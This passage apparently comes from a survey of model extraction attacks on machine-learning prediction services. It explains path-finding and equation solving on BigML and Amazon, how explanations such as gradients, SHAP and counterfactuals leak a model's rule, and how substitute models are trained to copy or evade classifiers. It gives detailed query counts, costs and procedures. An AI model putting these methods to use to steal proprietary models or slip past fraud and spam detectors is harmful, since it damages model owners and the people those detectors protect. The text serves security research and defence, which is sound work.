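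For yes/no features, path-finding needs roughly as many queries as the number of leaves times the number of features. A tree can be 20 tests deep and have only 21 leaves if one branch of every test leads straight to a leaf. With 1,024 features, path-finding would need about 21,500 queries for such a tree, while Bshouty and Haddad-Zaknoon's label-only algorithm needs more than a trillion for trees of that depth. Numeric features add a binary search for each threshold, which takes about 14 queries to locate a value between 0 and 10 to within 0.001.

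An attacker can miss a split when leaves share both a class and a confidence value. If the two ends of a range return the same identifier, the attacker assumes that nothing lies between them. BigML made such splits easier to find by accepting incomplete inputs. When a tree reached a test on a missing feature, it stopped and returned the prediction for that point in the tree. An attacker could therefore submit a blank application, then fill in one feature at a time. Only the feature in the tree's first test would change the answer, so the attacker could identify it and move down to the next layer. BigML's responses also listed the features on the path, so the attacker could see which feature the next test used.

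Tramèr and colleagues tried both versions on eight trees that BigML users had made public. They ran the trees locally and discarded any information that the online service would not have returned.

| Tree | Leaves | Distinct identifiers | Queries, complete inputs | Agreement on test data | Queries, incomplete inputs | Agreement on test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRS tax patterns | 318 | 318 | 101,057 | 100% | 29,609 | 100% |
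| Steak survey | 193 | 28 | 3,652 | 92.45% | 4,013 | 100% |
| GSS (social survey) | 159 | 113 | 7,434 | 99.98% | 2,752 | 100% |
| Email importance | 109 | 55 | 12,888 | 99.13% | 4,081 | 99.81% |
| Email spam | 219 | 78 | 42,324 | 87.20% | 21,808 | 99.70% |
| German credit | 26 | 25 | 1,722 | 100% | 1,150 | 100% |
| Medical charges (regression) | 49 | 49 | 5,966 | 100% | 1,788 | 100% |
| Bitcoin price (regression) | 155 | 155 | 31,956 | 100% | 7,390 | 100% |

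With complete inputs, the copy of the spam tree agreed with the original on all test inputs spread evenly over the feature space, but on only 87.2% of realistic emails. The splits that the attack missed evidently mattered mostly for combinations of words that people actually use. An attacker who tested the copy only on random inputs would have found no errors.

### Attacks on Amazon and BigML

Tramèr and colleagues also attacked their own models on the live services. On BigML, they put a credit-risk tree up for sale from one account and extracted it from another. In all the attacks listed here, the copy matched the target on every tested input.

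| Service | Data set | Queries | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Circles (artificial) | 278 | 28 seconds | $0.03 |
| Amazon | Handwritten digits | 650 | 70 seconds | $0.07 |
| Amazon | Iris flowers | 644 | 68 seconds | $0.07 |
| Amazon | Adult census data | 1,485 | 149 seconds | $0.15 |
| BigML | German credit | 1,150 | 631 seconds | Set by the owner |
| BigML | Steak survey | 4,013 | 2,088 seconds | Set by the owner |

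Most of the time was spent waiting for answers, which took about a tenth of a second per query on Amazon and half a second on BigML.

Amazon's models were a harder test because the service processed the inputs before passing them to the model. By default, it sorted each numeric feature into ranges that held equal numbers of training examples, then gave the model one yes/no feature for each range. It also turned each category, such as an occupation, into a separate yes/no feature. If the lender grouped ages this way, applicants between 30 and 40 who were otherwise identical might get the same score. An attacker who changed an age from 32 to 35 would then see no effect and might conclude that age was irrelevant.

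Tramèr and colleagues found the edges of the ranges by using binary search to locate values at which the score changed. They could then repeat Amazon's processing on their own computer and solve for the weights of the processed features. It helped that when a query left out a feature, the service set all the yes/no features derived from it to zero, so a query with a single feature filled in could isolate a single weight. The edges also revealed how the training data were distributed.

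Amazon's documentation left out some of these details. The researchers guessed how the service worked, extracted a model on that assumption, and checked whether its predictions matched the service's. They could reuse the same query responses to test several guesses. This approach suits an attacker who doesn't know the type of model but can narrow it down to a few candidates. It helps less against a custom system that could use almost any type of model.

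### Rounded scores and labels alone

When Tramèr and colleagues rounded the probabilities from their multiclass logistic models to four or five decimals, equation solving worked as well as before. Rounding to two or three decimals weakened the attack, but it still did far better than the label-only attacks. BigML already rounded its confidence values to five decimals, and Amazon gave 16 significant digits.

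Rounding protected some classification trees much more than it protected logistic models. Rounding makes a logistic model's equations slightly inaccurate, but it can make two leaves of a tree indistinguishable. Path-finding kept working on the tax and email-importance trees until the researchers rounded confidence to two decimals. On the other classification trees, rounding to three or four decimals severely disrupted it. Rounding confidence did not protect the regression trees, because each leaf already had a unique prediction.

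Removing the scores meant that attacks needed more queries, but it didn't prevent them. For two-class linear models, Lowd and Meek's line searches needed about 2,050 queries on average. Adaptive retraining needed only 827 to reach 99% agreement. This method trains a copy on random queries, queries the target on the inputs where the copy is least certain, and trains again. The averages below compare attacks with and without scores.

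| Target | Queries with scores | Agreement | Queries with labels only | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-class logistic regression | 41 | 100% | 827 | Over 99% |
| Multiclass logistic regression | 260 | 100% | 26,000 | Over 99.9% |
| Small neural networks | 5,410 | Over 99.9% | 108,200 | 99.16% on test data |

At Amazon's price of $0.0001 per prediction, 26,000 queries would have cost $2.60. Hiding the scores would hardly deter someone who wanted to get past a fraud detector, though it might deter a customer who only wanted to save on fees.

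Tramèr and colleagues didn't test label-only attacks on trees. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) later tested one that chooses the most informative queries, and it extracted trees using about 14 times as many queries as path-finding. *TrEEStealer* (2026), a paper mainly about a hardware attack, re-ran path-finding on ten new trees trained with BigML's default settings. Without confidence values, path-finding copied none of the eight classification trees perfectly. Agreement ranged from 95% on a tree with nine leaves down to 54%, little better than chance, on a two-class tree with 126 leaves. Confidence values improved the results significantly, and incomplete inputs helped even more. The near-perfect copies of 2016 therefore depended heavily on BigML's interface returning confidence values and accepting incomplete inputs.

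### Regression models

The owner of a regression model can't return only labels, because customers want the number itself. Rounding that number is weak protection for a linear model. If a model rounds its prices to the nearest dollar, an attacker can raise a feature by 1,000 units and divide the change in price by 1,000. The two rounding errors add up to at most a dollar, so the estimated weight is off by at most 0.001. A linear prediction doesn't flatten out over large steps as a probability does, although an input form may limit their size.

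The same approach works for some curved models. Oliynyk and colleagues describe an attack on support vector regression, which compares a new input with selected training examples. One version produces a quadratic formula containing each feature, its square and its product with every other feature. The attacker can treat each term as a separate feature with an unknown weight. Three features give 10 unknowns, including the constant, and 20 features give 231.

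Reith, Schneider and Tkachenko (2019), in *Efficiently Stealing your Machine Learning Models*, attacked a support vector regression system that locates people inside a building. The system computed on encrypted data to keep the model private. This kind of encryption stops people from reading the model during the computation, but users still receive the results and can learn the model from them. Reith et al. extracted a highly accurate model with 854 queries, and estimated that the attack would cost $0.09 at Amazon's prices and take seven minutes over the internet.

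Some regression models have no short formula to solve for, but an attacker can train a substitute instead. *Model Extraction Attacks against Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) did this for a network that predicted air quality. The substitute's predictions correlated closely with the target's even when training data were scarce. This is evidence that the substitute was a good copy, but it doesn't show which measurements the original relied on.

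An attacker who has the weights can sometimes also recover the settings the owner used to train the model. Ridge regression, for example, chooses weights that minimise the squared errors plus λ times the sum of the squared weights, so a larger λ favours smaller weights. At the minimum, the slope with respect to each weight is zero. If g is the slope of the squared errors for a weight w, then g + 2λw = 0, so λ = −g/(2w). Calculating g requires the training data, which most outsiders don't have. *Stealing Hyperparameters in Machine Learning* (2018) used this method to estimate such settings for several regression methods with relative errors below 0.0001.

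### Forests and boosted trees

Many predictive systems combine decision trees. Random forests average the trees' outputs, while gradient boosting adds up the outputs of trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that such ensembles would resist extraction better than single trees, but didn't test any.

This is to be expected because path-finding explores every region that has its own score, and in an ensemble each combination of leaves can form a separate region. Thirty trees that each test a different yes/no feature have 60 leaves in total but more than a billion combinations of leaves. An attacker who knew the trees were this simple could change one feature at a time and learn every tree's effect from 31 queries. This shortcut fails on most real ensembles because they usually have deeper trees, in which the effect of one feature depends on others.

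*From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) gives algorithms that provably reproduce single trees, random forests and boosted trees exactly when the attacker receives counterfactual explanations. *SoK* (2026) notes that this often takes orders of magnitude fewer queries than path-finding.

Attackers who have only scores can also train an approximate copy of the model. In *CUTPURSE*, Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on six data sets and five types of classifier. Their attack starts from a few realistic inputs and mixes or alters their values to produce varied queries. It then uses binary search between inputs with different classes to find points near the decision boundary, and trains a substitute of the same type as the target. On data with continuous features, the substitutes' rate of agreement with their targets was 7 percentage points higher than in an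 earlier attack that also received explanations. The attacker needs realistic data and has to identify the type of model.

### What prediction services return now

The Amazon service that Tramèr and colleagues attacked is closed to new users, according to AWS's *What is Amazon Machine Learning?*, and Amazon SageMaker AI has replaced it. The 2016 query counts and prices are therefore historical and don't estimate what an attack on Amazon would cost today.

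The outputs that made those attacks easy are still common. According to Google Cloud's reference pages, its tabular classifiers return a score for every class, and its tabular regression models return the predicted value, the limits of a prediction interval and a set of quantiles. A model's owner can put software in front of the model that passes on only some of these outputs, so an outsider may see less than the service returns.

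BigML's documentation still describes an option called "last prediction" for incomplete inputs. When a tree reaches a missing value, it returns the prediction and confidence of the parent node, which is close to what the 2016 attack exploited. The dashboard also has a form that lists a model's fields in order of importance, with a percentage beside each one. An outsider with access to that form could see the ranking without querying the model.

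## What explanations reveal beyond predictions

Some services give a reason with each decision. Suppose the lender with the rule 3a − 2b + 0c > 6 refuses an applicant with an income of 1, a debt of 5 and an age of 30. The applicant's score, 3a − 2b − 6, is −13. Some ways of explaining this refusal would reveal much more of the rule than others.

A gradient lists how fast the score changes as each feature rises. SHAP, a popular explanation tool, uses Shapley values to assign each feature a share of the gap between this score and the average score. LIME, another popular tool, alters the application many times, collects the model's answers and fits a simple linear model to them. It usually sorts each numeric feature into ranges, called bins, and reports a weight for the bin the applicant falls into. A counterfactual explanation gives the nearest application that would have succeeded.

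If the average applicant has an income of 4, a debt of 2 and an age of 40, the explanations might look like this:

| Explanation | What the applicant receives | What an attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (3, −2, 0) | The weights |
| SHAP | Income −9, debt −6, age 0 | How far each feature moved this score from the average |
| LIME | "Income below 2" and "debt above 3" both count against the applicant | Which features mattered near this application, and the edges of two bins |
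| Counterfactual | Income 4, debt 3, age 30 | A point on the decision boundary, and the direction in which it lies |

### Why one gradient is enough for a linear rule

The lender's model is linear, so an extra unit of income adds 3 to the score whatever the applicant's other details, and the gradient is (3, −2, 0) everywhere. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues point out in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2018) that a single gradient query therefore gives all the weights, however many features there are. The attacker can then work out the constant, −6, from the score of −13. Equation solving needed four queries for the same lender.

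If the lender reports the gradient of the approval probability p instead, every entry is multiplied by p(1 − p). An attacker who also sees p can divide this factor out.

As with equation solving, the zero gradient for age proves that age is irrelevant only if the rule is linear. For a decision tree, the gradient is zero for every feature almost everywhere, because the output stays constant until an input crosses a threshold.

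Milli and colleagues also prove that an attacker can use gradients to recover a neural network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. Such a network is linear within any region where the same neurons are active, so its gradient changes only at the edges of these regions. Suppose one neuron adds 3a − 2b to the output whenever that sum is positive. The gradients on the two sides of its edge differ by (3, −2), so an attacker can recover these weights, up to an overall sign, by finding the edge with binary search and subtracting one gradient from the other. The attacker then determines the sign by making more queries and solving a set of linear equations.

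With explanations, the number of queries grows roughly as h log h for a network with h hidden neurons and does not depend on the number of features, d. With predictions alone, it would grow at least as fast as d × h. The proof requires the neurons' weight vectors to be linearly independent, so it does not cover networks with more hidden neurons than features.

Copying a model can take fewer gradient queries than label queries partly because each gradient contains one number per feature. *SoK* reports that a copy of a network for handwritten digits reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 label queries. The images have 784 pixels, so those 10 gradients contained at least 7,840 numbers. Some models still take millions of queries to copy with gradients. In another experiment that *SoK* describes, gradients cut the queries needed for an 81% accurate copy of an image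 classifier from 20 million to 2.5 million.

### What a counterfactual gives away about a linear rule

The refused applicant had (1, 5, 30), and the counterfactual was (4, 3, 30). The difference, (3, −2, 0), matches the lender's weights. The shortest route to a flat boundary meets it at a right angle, and the weights of a linear rule point in that same direction, so in general the difference is a multiple of the weights. Putting the counterfactual into 3a − 2b gives the threshold, 6, so the attacker recovers the whole rule from one explanation.

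If the lender instead measures distance by adding up the sizes of the changes, the closest successful application changes only income, from 1 to about 5.33. The attacker learns that income has the largest weight but not how much debt counts. If the lender measures distance by the largest single change, the closest successful application raises income by 2.6 and lowers debt by 2.6, so the attacker learns the signs of the weights but not their sizes.

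The attacker then needs more boundary points. With summed changes, raising the applicant's debt from 5 to 6 raises the counterfactual income from 5.33 to 6. One more unit of debt therefore requires two-thirds of a unit more income, so debt has −2/3 of income's weight. Changing the applicant's age leaves the counterfactual income at 5.33, so age has no weight.

Otto and colleagues turn this into general bounds for a linear classifier with p features:

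| Distance measure | Ordinary counterfactuals needed | Robust counterfactuals needed |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth, such as straight-line distance | 1 | 1, plus 1 label |
| Summed changes or largest single change | p + 1 | p + 1, plus p + 1 labels |

A robust counterfactual would still succeed if the applicant's details shifted slightly. With a safety margin of 1 in straight-line distance, the lender would suggest about (4.83, 2.45, 30). The direction from the original application is the same as before, so the attacker still gets the relative weights. To find the threshold, the attacker has to subtract the margin and use the label to tell which side of the boundary the application started on.

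Otto and colleagues conclude that robust counterfactuals add privacy. The gain seems small, because someone who asks why the lender refused a loan already knows the label. Otto and colleagues' calculation assumes that the attacker knows the margin, but an attacker who didn't could find where the label changes by binary search between the application and the counterfactual.

The exactness of the explanations matters more. The bounds assume that the system always finds the best counterfactual, but many real systems use approximate searches. They also assume that every feature can take any value, and a lender is unlikely to advise anyone to change their age. If the system holds age fixed, the zero in (3, −2, 0) gives no information about age's weight, so the attacker has to compare counterfactuals for applicants of different ages.

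People who can't choose their inputs could still pool their results. Suppose the lender refused an applicant with an income of 1 and approved one with an income of 4, and both had a debt of 1 and were the same age. A straight line crosses a flat boundary only once, so an otherwise identical applicant with an income of 7 must also be approved. Otto and colleagues give formulas for every decision that past answers determine in this way. Counterfactuals determine many more, because no application closer to the original than its nearest counterfactual can get a different decision.

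For curved boundaries, attackers have mostly used counterfactuals as extra training examples for a substitute model. *SoK* reports about 93% fidelity after 1,000 queries on census data, for an attacker who knew how each feature was distributed but not how the features depended on each other. In a later attack, the attacker also requests the counterfactual of each counterfactual, which supplies points on both sides of the boundary.

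### Rebuilding a decision tree from counterfactuals

The tree reconstruction attack of Khouna and colleagues recovers the target's decisions exactly. It assumes that the attacker can submit an application together with an allowed range for each feature. The service then returns a counterfactual, which is an application within those ranges that gets a different decision, or reports that none exists. The counterfactual must be locally optimal, meaning that no small adjustment would bring it closer to the original application while keeping the different decision.

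Take the lender's tree from the previous section, which refuses incomes of 3 or less and, above that, approves debts of up to 2. Income and debt range from 0 to 10 and age from 0 to 100. The attacker always queries the centre of a box:

1. In the full box, the lender refuses (5, 5, 50) and returns (5, 2, 50). Only debt has changed, so the attacker cuts the box at a debt of 2.
2. In the part with debts above 2, the lender refuses (5, 6, 50) and finds no counterfactual. It must refuse everyone in this part.
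3. In the part with debts up to 2, the lender approves (5, 1, 50) and returns (3, 1, 50). The attacker cuts this part at an income of 3.
4. For incomes up to 3, the lender refuses (1.5, 1, 50) and finds no counterfactual.
5. For incomes above 3, the lender approves (6.5, 1, 50) and finds no counterfactual.

The two trees make the same decision about every possible applicant, even though the copy tests debt first and the original tests income first. The attacker has also proved that age is irrelevant, because the boxes in steps 2, 4 and 5 cover every age from 0 to 100. No finite number of labels could prove this for a continuous feature without further assumptions about the model.

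The worst-case number of queries depends on how many thresholds the tree uses for each feature. If it uses s₁ thresholds on the first feature, s₂ on the second and so on, they divide the space into (s₁ + 1)(s₂ + 1)… cells. Khouna and colleagues prove that the number of queries grows at most in proportion to the number of cells. Their analysis gives a maximum of one less than twice the number of cells, or 7 queries for the lender's four cells. Features that the tree never tests don't increase this maximum.

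The attack is guaranteed to produce an exact copy, but the number of cells can still be enormous. Ten features with three thresholds each make 1,048,576 cells, and the attack could take almost 2.1 million queries if neighbouring cells had different labels, as on a chessboard. In the most favourable case, someone who already knew the tree could confirm it with 2n + 1 queries for n thresholds, which is 61 here. Khouna and colleagues prove that no method that works by repeatedly dividing boxes can guarantee a better ratio of queries to this minimum.

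Khouna and colleagues tested the attack on trees trained on five data sets, with depth limits from 4 to 10 or no limit. The attack needed far fewer queries than path-finding, even though path-finding received a unique identifier for every leaf. The attack also recovered random forests of up to 100 trees, and the number of queries grew more slowly than the size of the forest. But all the forests used a data set with only five features, three of them yes/no, which limits the number of possible cells. A forest with dozens of numeric features could be much harder to recover.

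The main weakness is the assumption about the service. Magara and colleagues object that deployed explanation services rarely return the nearest counterfactual within a box the user chooses. Rougher counterfactuals are a smaller problem, because an attacker can move each one towards the original application with ordinary queries until the decision changes. But if the service's search misses a small region and it reports that the box contains no counterfactual, the copy will be wrong in that region.

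### Whether feature rankings help an attacker

*AUTOLYCUS* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2023) uses SHAP and LIME explanations to choose its next queries, although these explanations don't point to the decision boundary. The attacker knows the type of model, the names of the classes and the range of each feature. The attack starts from a few realistic inputs and asks for a label and an explanation for each. It changes the features that the explanation ranks highest, sends the changed inputs to the classifier, and repeats until it runs out of queries. It then trains a substitute model on all the answers.

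Oksuz and colleagues tested the attack on six data sets, with decision trees, logistic regression, naive Bayes and k-nearest neighbours, which classifies an input by the most similar training examples. They report high agreement with the target from fewer queries than equation solving, path-finding or Lowd and Meek's method needed. *SoK*, a later review by the same three researchers, reports that the attack got no useful information from pixel-level explanations of images and needed more varied starting data for complex trees.

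*SoK* reports high agreement after 100 queries for a logistic regression model of breast cancer data. This headline result is less impressive than it sounds, because the data set has 30 features and an attacker who received exact probabilities could have solved for the whole model with 31 queries. When Magara and colleagues re-ran the LIME version of AUTOLYCUS with the same 100-query budget, it agreed with the target on only 62.6% of test inputs, averaged over ten retrained targets.

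AUTOLYCUS can work well for reasons other than the explanations, so Magara and colleagues tested its parts separately. They used their six data sets and added random forests to the original four types of model, which made 30 combinations of data set and model.

Magara and colleagues first replaced the explanation's ranking with a random choice of features. Compared with random choice, SHAP rankings lowered fidelity by an average of 0.16 percentage points and LIME rankings by 0.64 points, both well within the margin of error. Some individual effects were large, however. On mushroom data, SHAP rankings raised fidelity by 9.8 points for decision trees and lowered it by 11.2 points for logistic regression. The researchers found no general rule for predicting which targets would benefit.

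LIME's bin edges did help the attack. One version chose new feature values just outside the edges of the current bin, and the other moved one unit up or down from the current value. Using the edges raised fidelity by 6.7 points on average, and by 41 points for a logistic regression model that predicts crops. This is probably because a one-unit step barely changes a feature with a wide range, while using the edges spreads the queries out.

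But LIME, by default, places the edges at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of a background data set, so they aren't the target model's thresholds and would be the same for any model explained with that data. The lender's LIME explanation had edges at an income of 2 and a debt of 3, and neither number appears in the lender's rule. An attacker with similar data can calculate similar edges. Magara and colleagues tried this on the 12 combinations where the edges had clearly helped, and the attacker's own edges worked as well as the service's. For the crop model, a single example of each crop was enough to calculate them. The service's edges had a clear advantage, averaging 5.4 points, only when the attacker had examples from well under half of the classes.

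CUTPURSE, the attack that Magara and colleagues built from these findings, requests no explanations. It adds the attacker's own bin edges to the varied queries and boundary search described earlier.

| Attack | Information from explanations | Mean fidelity over 30 targets |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of features, no bin edges | None | 68.8% |
| AUTOLYCUS without bin edges | Ranking | 69.6% |
| AUTOLYCUS | Ranking and bin edges | 76.3% |
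| Random choice of features, attacker's own bin edges | None | 76.8% |
| CUTPURSE | None | 80.1% |

On the four data sets with continuous features, CUTPURSE led AUTOLYCUS by 7.0 points, and by 16.3 points when the service withheld its bin edges. These figures show that CUTPURSE is the better attack, but they don't measure how much an explanation leaks, because CUTPURSE also chooses its queries differently. The fairer comparison is between AUTOLYCUS and a version of it that uses random features and makes its own bin edges, and these differ by only half a point.

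CUTPURSE did worse than AUTOLYCUS by an average of 2.5 points on the two data sets with only categorical features, and sometimes also did worse when limited to 100 queries. The study covers LIME and SHAP with default settings on tabular data, so it doesn't show that explanations of neural networks are harmless.

It also tests only one use of SHAP, and an attacker can learn much more from the exact attributions than from their ranking. In a linear model, a feature's attribution is its weight times its difference from the average, under the common version of SHAP that fills in missing features from background data. The refused applicant's income had an attribution of −9. An income of 6, which is 5 higher, would get +6. The attribution rises by 15 when income rises by 5, so the weight is 3. Two applications that differ in every feature are therefore enough to recover all the weights, if the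 attributions are exact and refer to the score. According to *SoK*, commercial services generally return approximations, which would make the recovered weights less precise.

### Explaining decisions while keeping the rule secret

An explanation often gives an attacker directly what they could work out from predictions. Changing each feature slightly and comparing the scores gives an approximate gradient. The explanation method LIME needs only the model's predictions, so an attacker can run it too. *SoK* describes attacks in which the attacker constructs explanations when the service provides none, so switching off explanations may do little to prevent attacks.

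How much the shortcut helps depends on what else the service returns. A gradient saves the attacker three queries out of four if the lender already reports exact scores, while a single counterfactual can replace dozens of queries if the lender returns only decisions. Counterfactuals can also provide information that predictions can't, because statements such as "this is the nearest successful application" and "there is no successful application in this box" cover infinitely many inputs at once. The strongest results on counterfactuals are therefore compatible with Magara and colleagues' finding that rankings add little.

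Regulation may make the conflict worse. Otto and colleagues note that banking guidance and European data-protection rules emphasise transparency, which encourages banks to use linear models, the kind that a single exact counterfactual can expose. Khouna and colleagues cite the transparency requirements of the EU's AI Act as a reason for services to add explanations.

A duty to give reasons needn't include publishing gradients or answering unlimited hypothetical questions. The lender could tell the applicant only that income and debt counted against them, in that order. This would reveal little about the weights, but it wouldn't tell the applicant how much debt to repay. If the lender names an amount that would change the decision, it reveals a point on or near the boundary.

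The lender could add noise to its counterfactuals. *SoK* describes an experiment in which a formal privacy method reduced extraction towards the level achieved without counterfactuals, while the explanations kept some of their usefulness. Khouna and colleagues, presenting their attack in 2025, suggested limiting the number of requests, restricting the regions users can ask about, and auditing queries. The lender could also explain only genuine applications, which would stop an attacker from working through a tree box by box. This would not protect a linear rule if the lender returned exact counterfactuals under straight-line distance, because one refused applicant would receive enough information to reconstruct the rule.

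## Experiments that train a substitute model on the answers

Equation solving and path-finding work only if the attacker knows what kind of model produces the answers. An attacker who doesn't know can use the answers as training data and fit a substitute model to them. *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?* (2026) sets out the usual loop:

1. Start with a small set of inputs, called seeds.
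2. Send them to the target and record its answers.
3. Train the substitute on these inputs and answers.
4. Use the substitute to create new inputs, and send those to the target.
5. Add the results to the training data, train again, and repeat until the query budget runs out.

The attacker has to choose a type of substitute, and a bad choice limits how closely it can match the classifier. A linear substitute can't copy a lender's classifier that approves only middle incomes, however many queries it learns from. Khouna and colleagues found that decision trees and random forests were easier to copy with a substitute of the same type.

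### Where the queries come from

An attacker can generate random inputs easily, without knowing anything about the target's data. Random inputs can work even for text classifiers. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) cites a 2020 attack that copied language classifiers using random or unrelated text. But many random queries are wasted. If a lender approves incomes above some threshold between 0 and 10, a hundred random incomes will typically narrow the threshold to a range about 0.2 wide, while ten queries chosen by binary search narrow it to 0.01.

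Adaptive retraining, described earlier and also known as active learning, wastes fewer queries because it concentrates on inputs for which the substitute's predictions are uncertain, usually those near its decision boundary. However, the substitute's confident predictions can also be wrong. If the lender also refuses everyone over 90 and no query has included anyone that old, the substitute has no uncertainty there to guide the attacker. Mixing in some random queries reduces this risk.

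For images, attackers often use real pictures from another source. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) reviews 47 attacks on image classifiers and sorts them by the attacker's data. Attackers had images from the same distribution as the target's training data, images of the same kind of thing from elsewhere, unrelated images, or no real images at all. Knockoff Nets, a well-known attack from 2019, uses unrelated images and can learn during the attack which ones are most useful.

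An attacker without real data can train a second network, called a generator, to produce the queries. *FlowGuard* (2026) describes two such attacks. MAZE trains the generator together with the substitute. DisGUIDE trains several substitutes and favours generated inputs on which they disagree, because the target's answer then shows that at least one of them is wrong. Like random inputs, generated queries can be easy for the target's owner to spot.

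### Early attacks on image classifiers

In work published in 2017, Nicolas Papernot and colleagues used a substitute to find adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a model misclassify them. Most methods for finding these changes need access to the model's parameters, so the researchers trained a substitute, found adversarial examples for it, and tried them on the target. Each round of their method doubles the training set by adding one altered version of every input. Starting from 100 seed images, six rounds produce 6,400 labelled images.

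Oliynyk and colleagues call the share of examples made to fool the substitute that also fool the target "transferability". An attack can achieve high transferability without copying the target closely, and many papers that report transferability don't report how well the substitute performs the target's task.

In 2019, Jagielski and colleagues distinguished a copy's accuracy from its fidelity, which is how often it agrees with the target. The two can differ a lot. Suppose a two-class target is 85% accurate and its copy is 90% accurate. If the copy's mistakes are all among the target's mistakes, the models agree on 95% of inputs. If they never make the same mistake, they agree on only 75%.

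Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, list a 2022 attack in which the copy classified 98.13% of handwritten digits correctly and its target only 92.03%. The two must therefore have disagreed on at least 6.1% of the digits, so the copy's fidelity was at most 93.9%.

### Probing ten classifiers with 1,000 queries

Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), in *Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains*, tested how little an attacker needs to learn to evade a classifier. Their simulated attacker knew the number, type and range of the features and saw only "accept" or "reject". The attacker tried random inputs until it had found one of each class, then used 1,000 queries to explore the boundary.

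For each query, the attacker picked an accepted input and a rejected one, took the midpoint between them, and moved from it at a right angle to the line joining the two. This kept the queries near the decision boundary while spreading them along it. The attacker then trained a linear substitute model on the answers and used it to select 2,000 new inputs that the target would probably accept.

The substitute was linear in every column of results below. The target was linear in the first three columns and a decision tree in the last.

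| Data set | Features | Target's accuracy | Substitute's accuracy | Evasion, linear target | Evasion, decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (0 and 8) | 16 | 98% | 92% | 93% | 63% |
| Credit | 61 | 79% | 71% | 80% | 42% |
| Cancer | 10 | 97% | 95% | 99% | 89% |
| Qsar (chemicals) | 41 | 87% | 42% | 99% | 76% |
| Sonar | 60 | 88% | 61% | 98% | 62% |
| Theorem | 51 | 72% | 57% | 87% | 79% |
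| Diabetes | 8 | 78% | 71% | 95% | 63% |
| Spambase (email) | 57 | 91% | 59% | 71% | 11% |
| KDD99 (network intrusion) | 41 | 99% | 55% | 93% | 54% |
| CAPTCHA (mouse movements) | 26 | 100% | 91% | 97% | 83% |

On the Qsar dataset, the substitute was right less than half the time, yet 99% of the attack inputs evaded the target. The accuracies of the substitute and the target imply that they agreed on at most 55% of the original data. Sethi and Kantardzic conclude that partial reverse engineering is enough for evasion.

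This seems to overstate how well the substitute worked. On Qsar, the attacker needed about 50 random inputs on average to find one of each class. A simpler attack used no substitute and made random changes to inputs the target had already accepted, and the target accepted 99% of its queries. The target apparently accepted nearly everything in the feature space, so almost any invented input would have evaded it. The experiment also didn't require the attack inputs to be useful to an attacker. For example, a point that a spam filter accepts may not correspond to an email that sells anything.

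The Spambase tree was the hardest target. It used only a few of the 57 features, and Sethi and Kantardzic explain that the attack spread its changes over all 57 and missed the ones the tree relied on. An attacker who had identified those features would probably have done much better.

Sethi and Kantardzic also attacked models on Google's prediction service of the time. For Spambase, the substitute was only 48% accurate, but every attack input evaded the target. This paper and a shorter version of the study, *'Security Theater'* (Sethi, Kantardzic and Ryu, 2018), suggest that reverse engineering could be a goal in itself because it shows which features are important. Their results give little support for this, since a substitute that is right about half the time is a poor guide to what the target relies on, even if it is good enough for evasion.

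### Results with labels only and with the wrong data

A more recent comparison, reported by Wang and Luan, shows more clearly what attackers lose when the target returns only labels. It used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. When the attacker queried with unrelated real images, as in Knockoff Nets, the substitute's accuracy was 87.3% with scores and 83.5% with labels only. When the attacker instead altered a few seed images, as Papernot and colleagues did, accuracy was 75.5% with scores and 62.6% with labels only. A good supply of real images therefore mattered more here than access to scores.

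The query images have to suit the target's task. Wang and Luan also attacked a classifier of medical tissue images that was 85.72% accurate, using everyday photographs and a different set of medical images as queries. They list accuracies of 34.69% for the substitute trained on scores and 36.32% for the one trained on labels, although their text gives 37.06% and 40.15%. They describe this as recovering meaningful behaviour. The substitutes did better than guessing among the nine classes, which would be right about 11% of the time, but they were too inaccurate to use in place of the target.

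Published results don't clearly show what a typical attack achieves. In Wang and Luan's list of attacks with scores on CIFAR-10, one substitute reached 29.58% accuracy when its target had 90.71%, and another reached 94.86% when its target had 95.54%. The target and substitute architectures varied from attack to attack, and the list doesn't give the number of queries. Oliynyk and colleagues found that only a small fraction of published attacks are comparable with one another, and that few papers state exactly what the attacker knows.

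Fidelity in the strict sense isn't very useful for regression models, because two models rarely return exactly the same number. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) instead measures R² between the target's outputs and the substitute's after 500 queries. R² is 1 if the outputs match perfectly and 0 if the substitute does no better than always returning the target's average. As with fidelity, a substitute can score high while ignoring a feature the target uses. If age accounted for 1% of the variation in a lender's interest rates, independently of the other features, a substitute that ignored age could still reach 0.99.

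### Why a faithful copy can use the wrong features

An attacker who inspects the substitute may be tempted to assume that whatever it relies on, the target relies on too.

Suppose a lender receives two income figures for each applicant, one declared on the form and one from a credit record. The lender's classifier uses only declared income and approves applicants above 3, while an attacker's substitute applies the same threshold to recorded income only. For ordinary applicants the incomes are nearly the same, so the models disagree only when the threshold falls between the two figures. If incomes are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and the two figures differ by up to 0.01, the models agree on 99.95% of applicants.

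The two models often disagree when someone varies declared and recorded income separately. For example, the lender's model approves an applicant with a declared income of 4 and a recorded income of 2, but the substitute refuses. If each figure is drawn independently from the range 0 to 10, the models agree only 58% of the time.

Standard training methods don't solve this problem. Many of them penalise large squared weights, as ridge regression does, and that penalty is lowest when two nearly identical features each get half the weight. An attacker who read those weights would conclude that recorded income counted for half of the decision, even though the classifier didn't use it.

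Thousands of real applications would hardly distinguish the two rules, because the two incomes in each always match, but Sethi and Kantardzic's sideways steps would distinguish them quickly. For example, the midpoint between an approved applicant with incomes of (4, 4) and a refused one with (2, 2) is (3, 3), and a small step sideways gives (3.2, 2.8). The lender approves this application, so it can't be deciding on recorded income alone.

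### Comparing a copy's features with the target's

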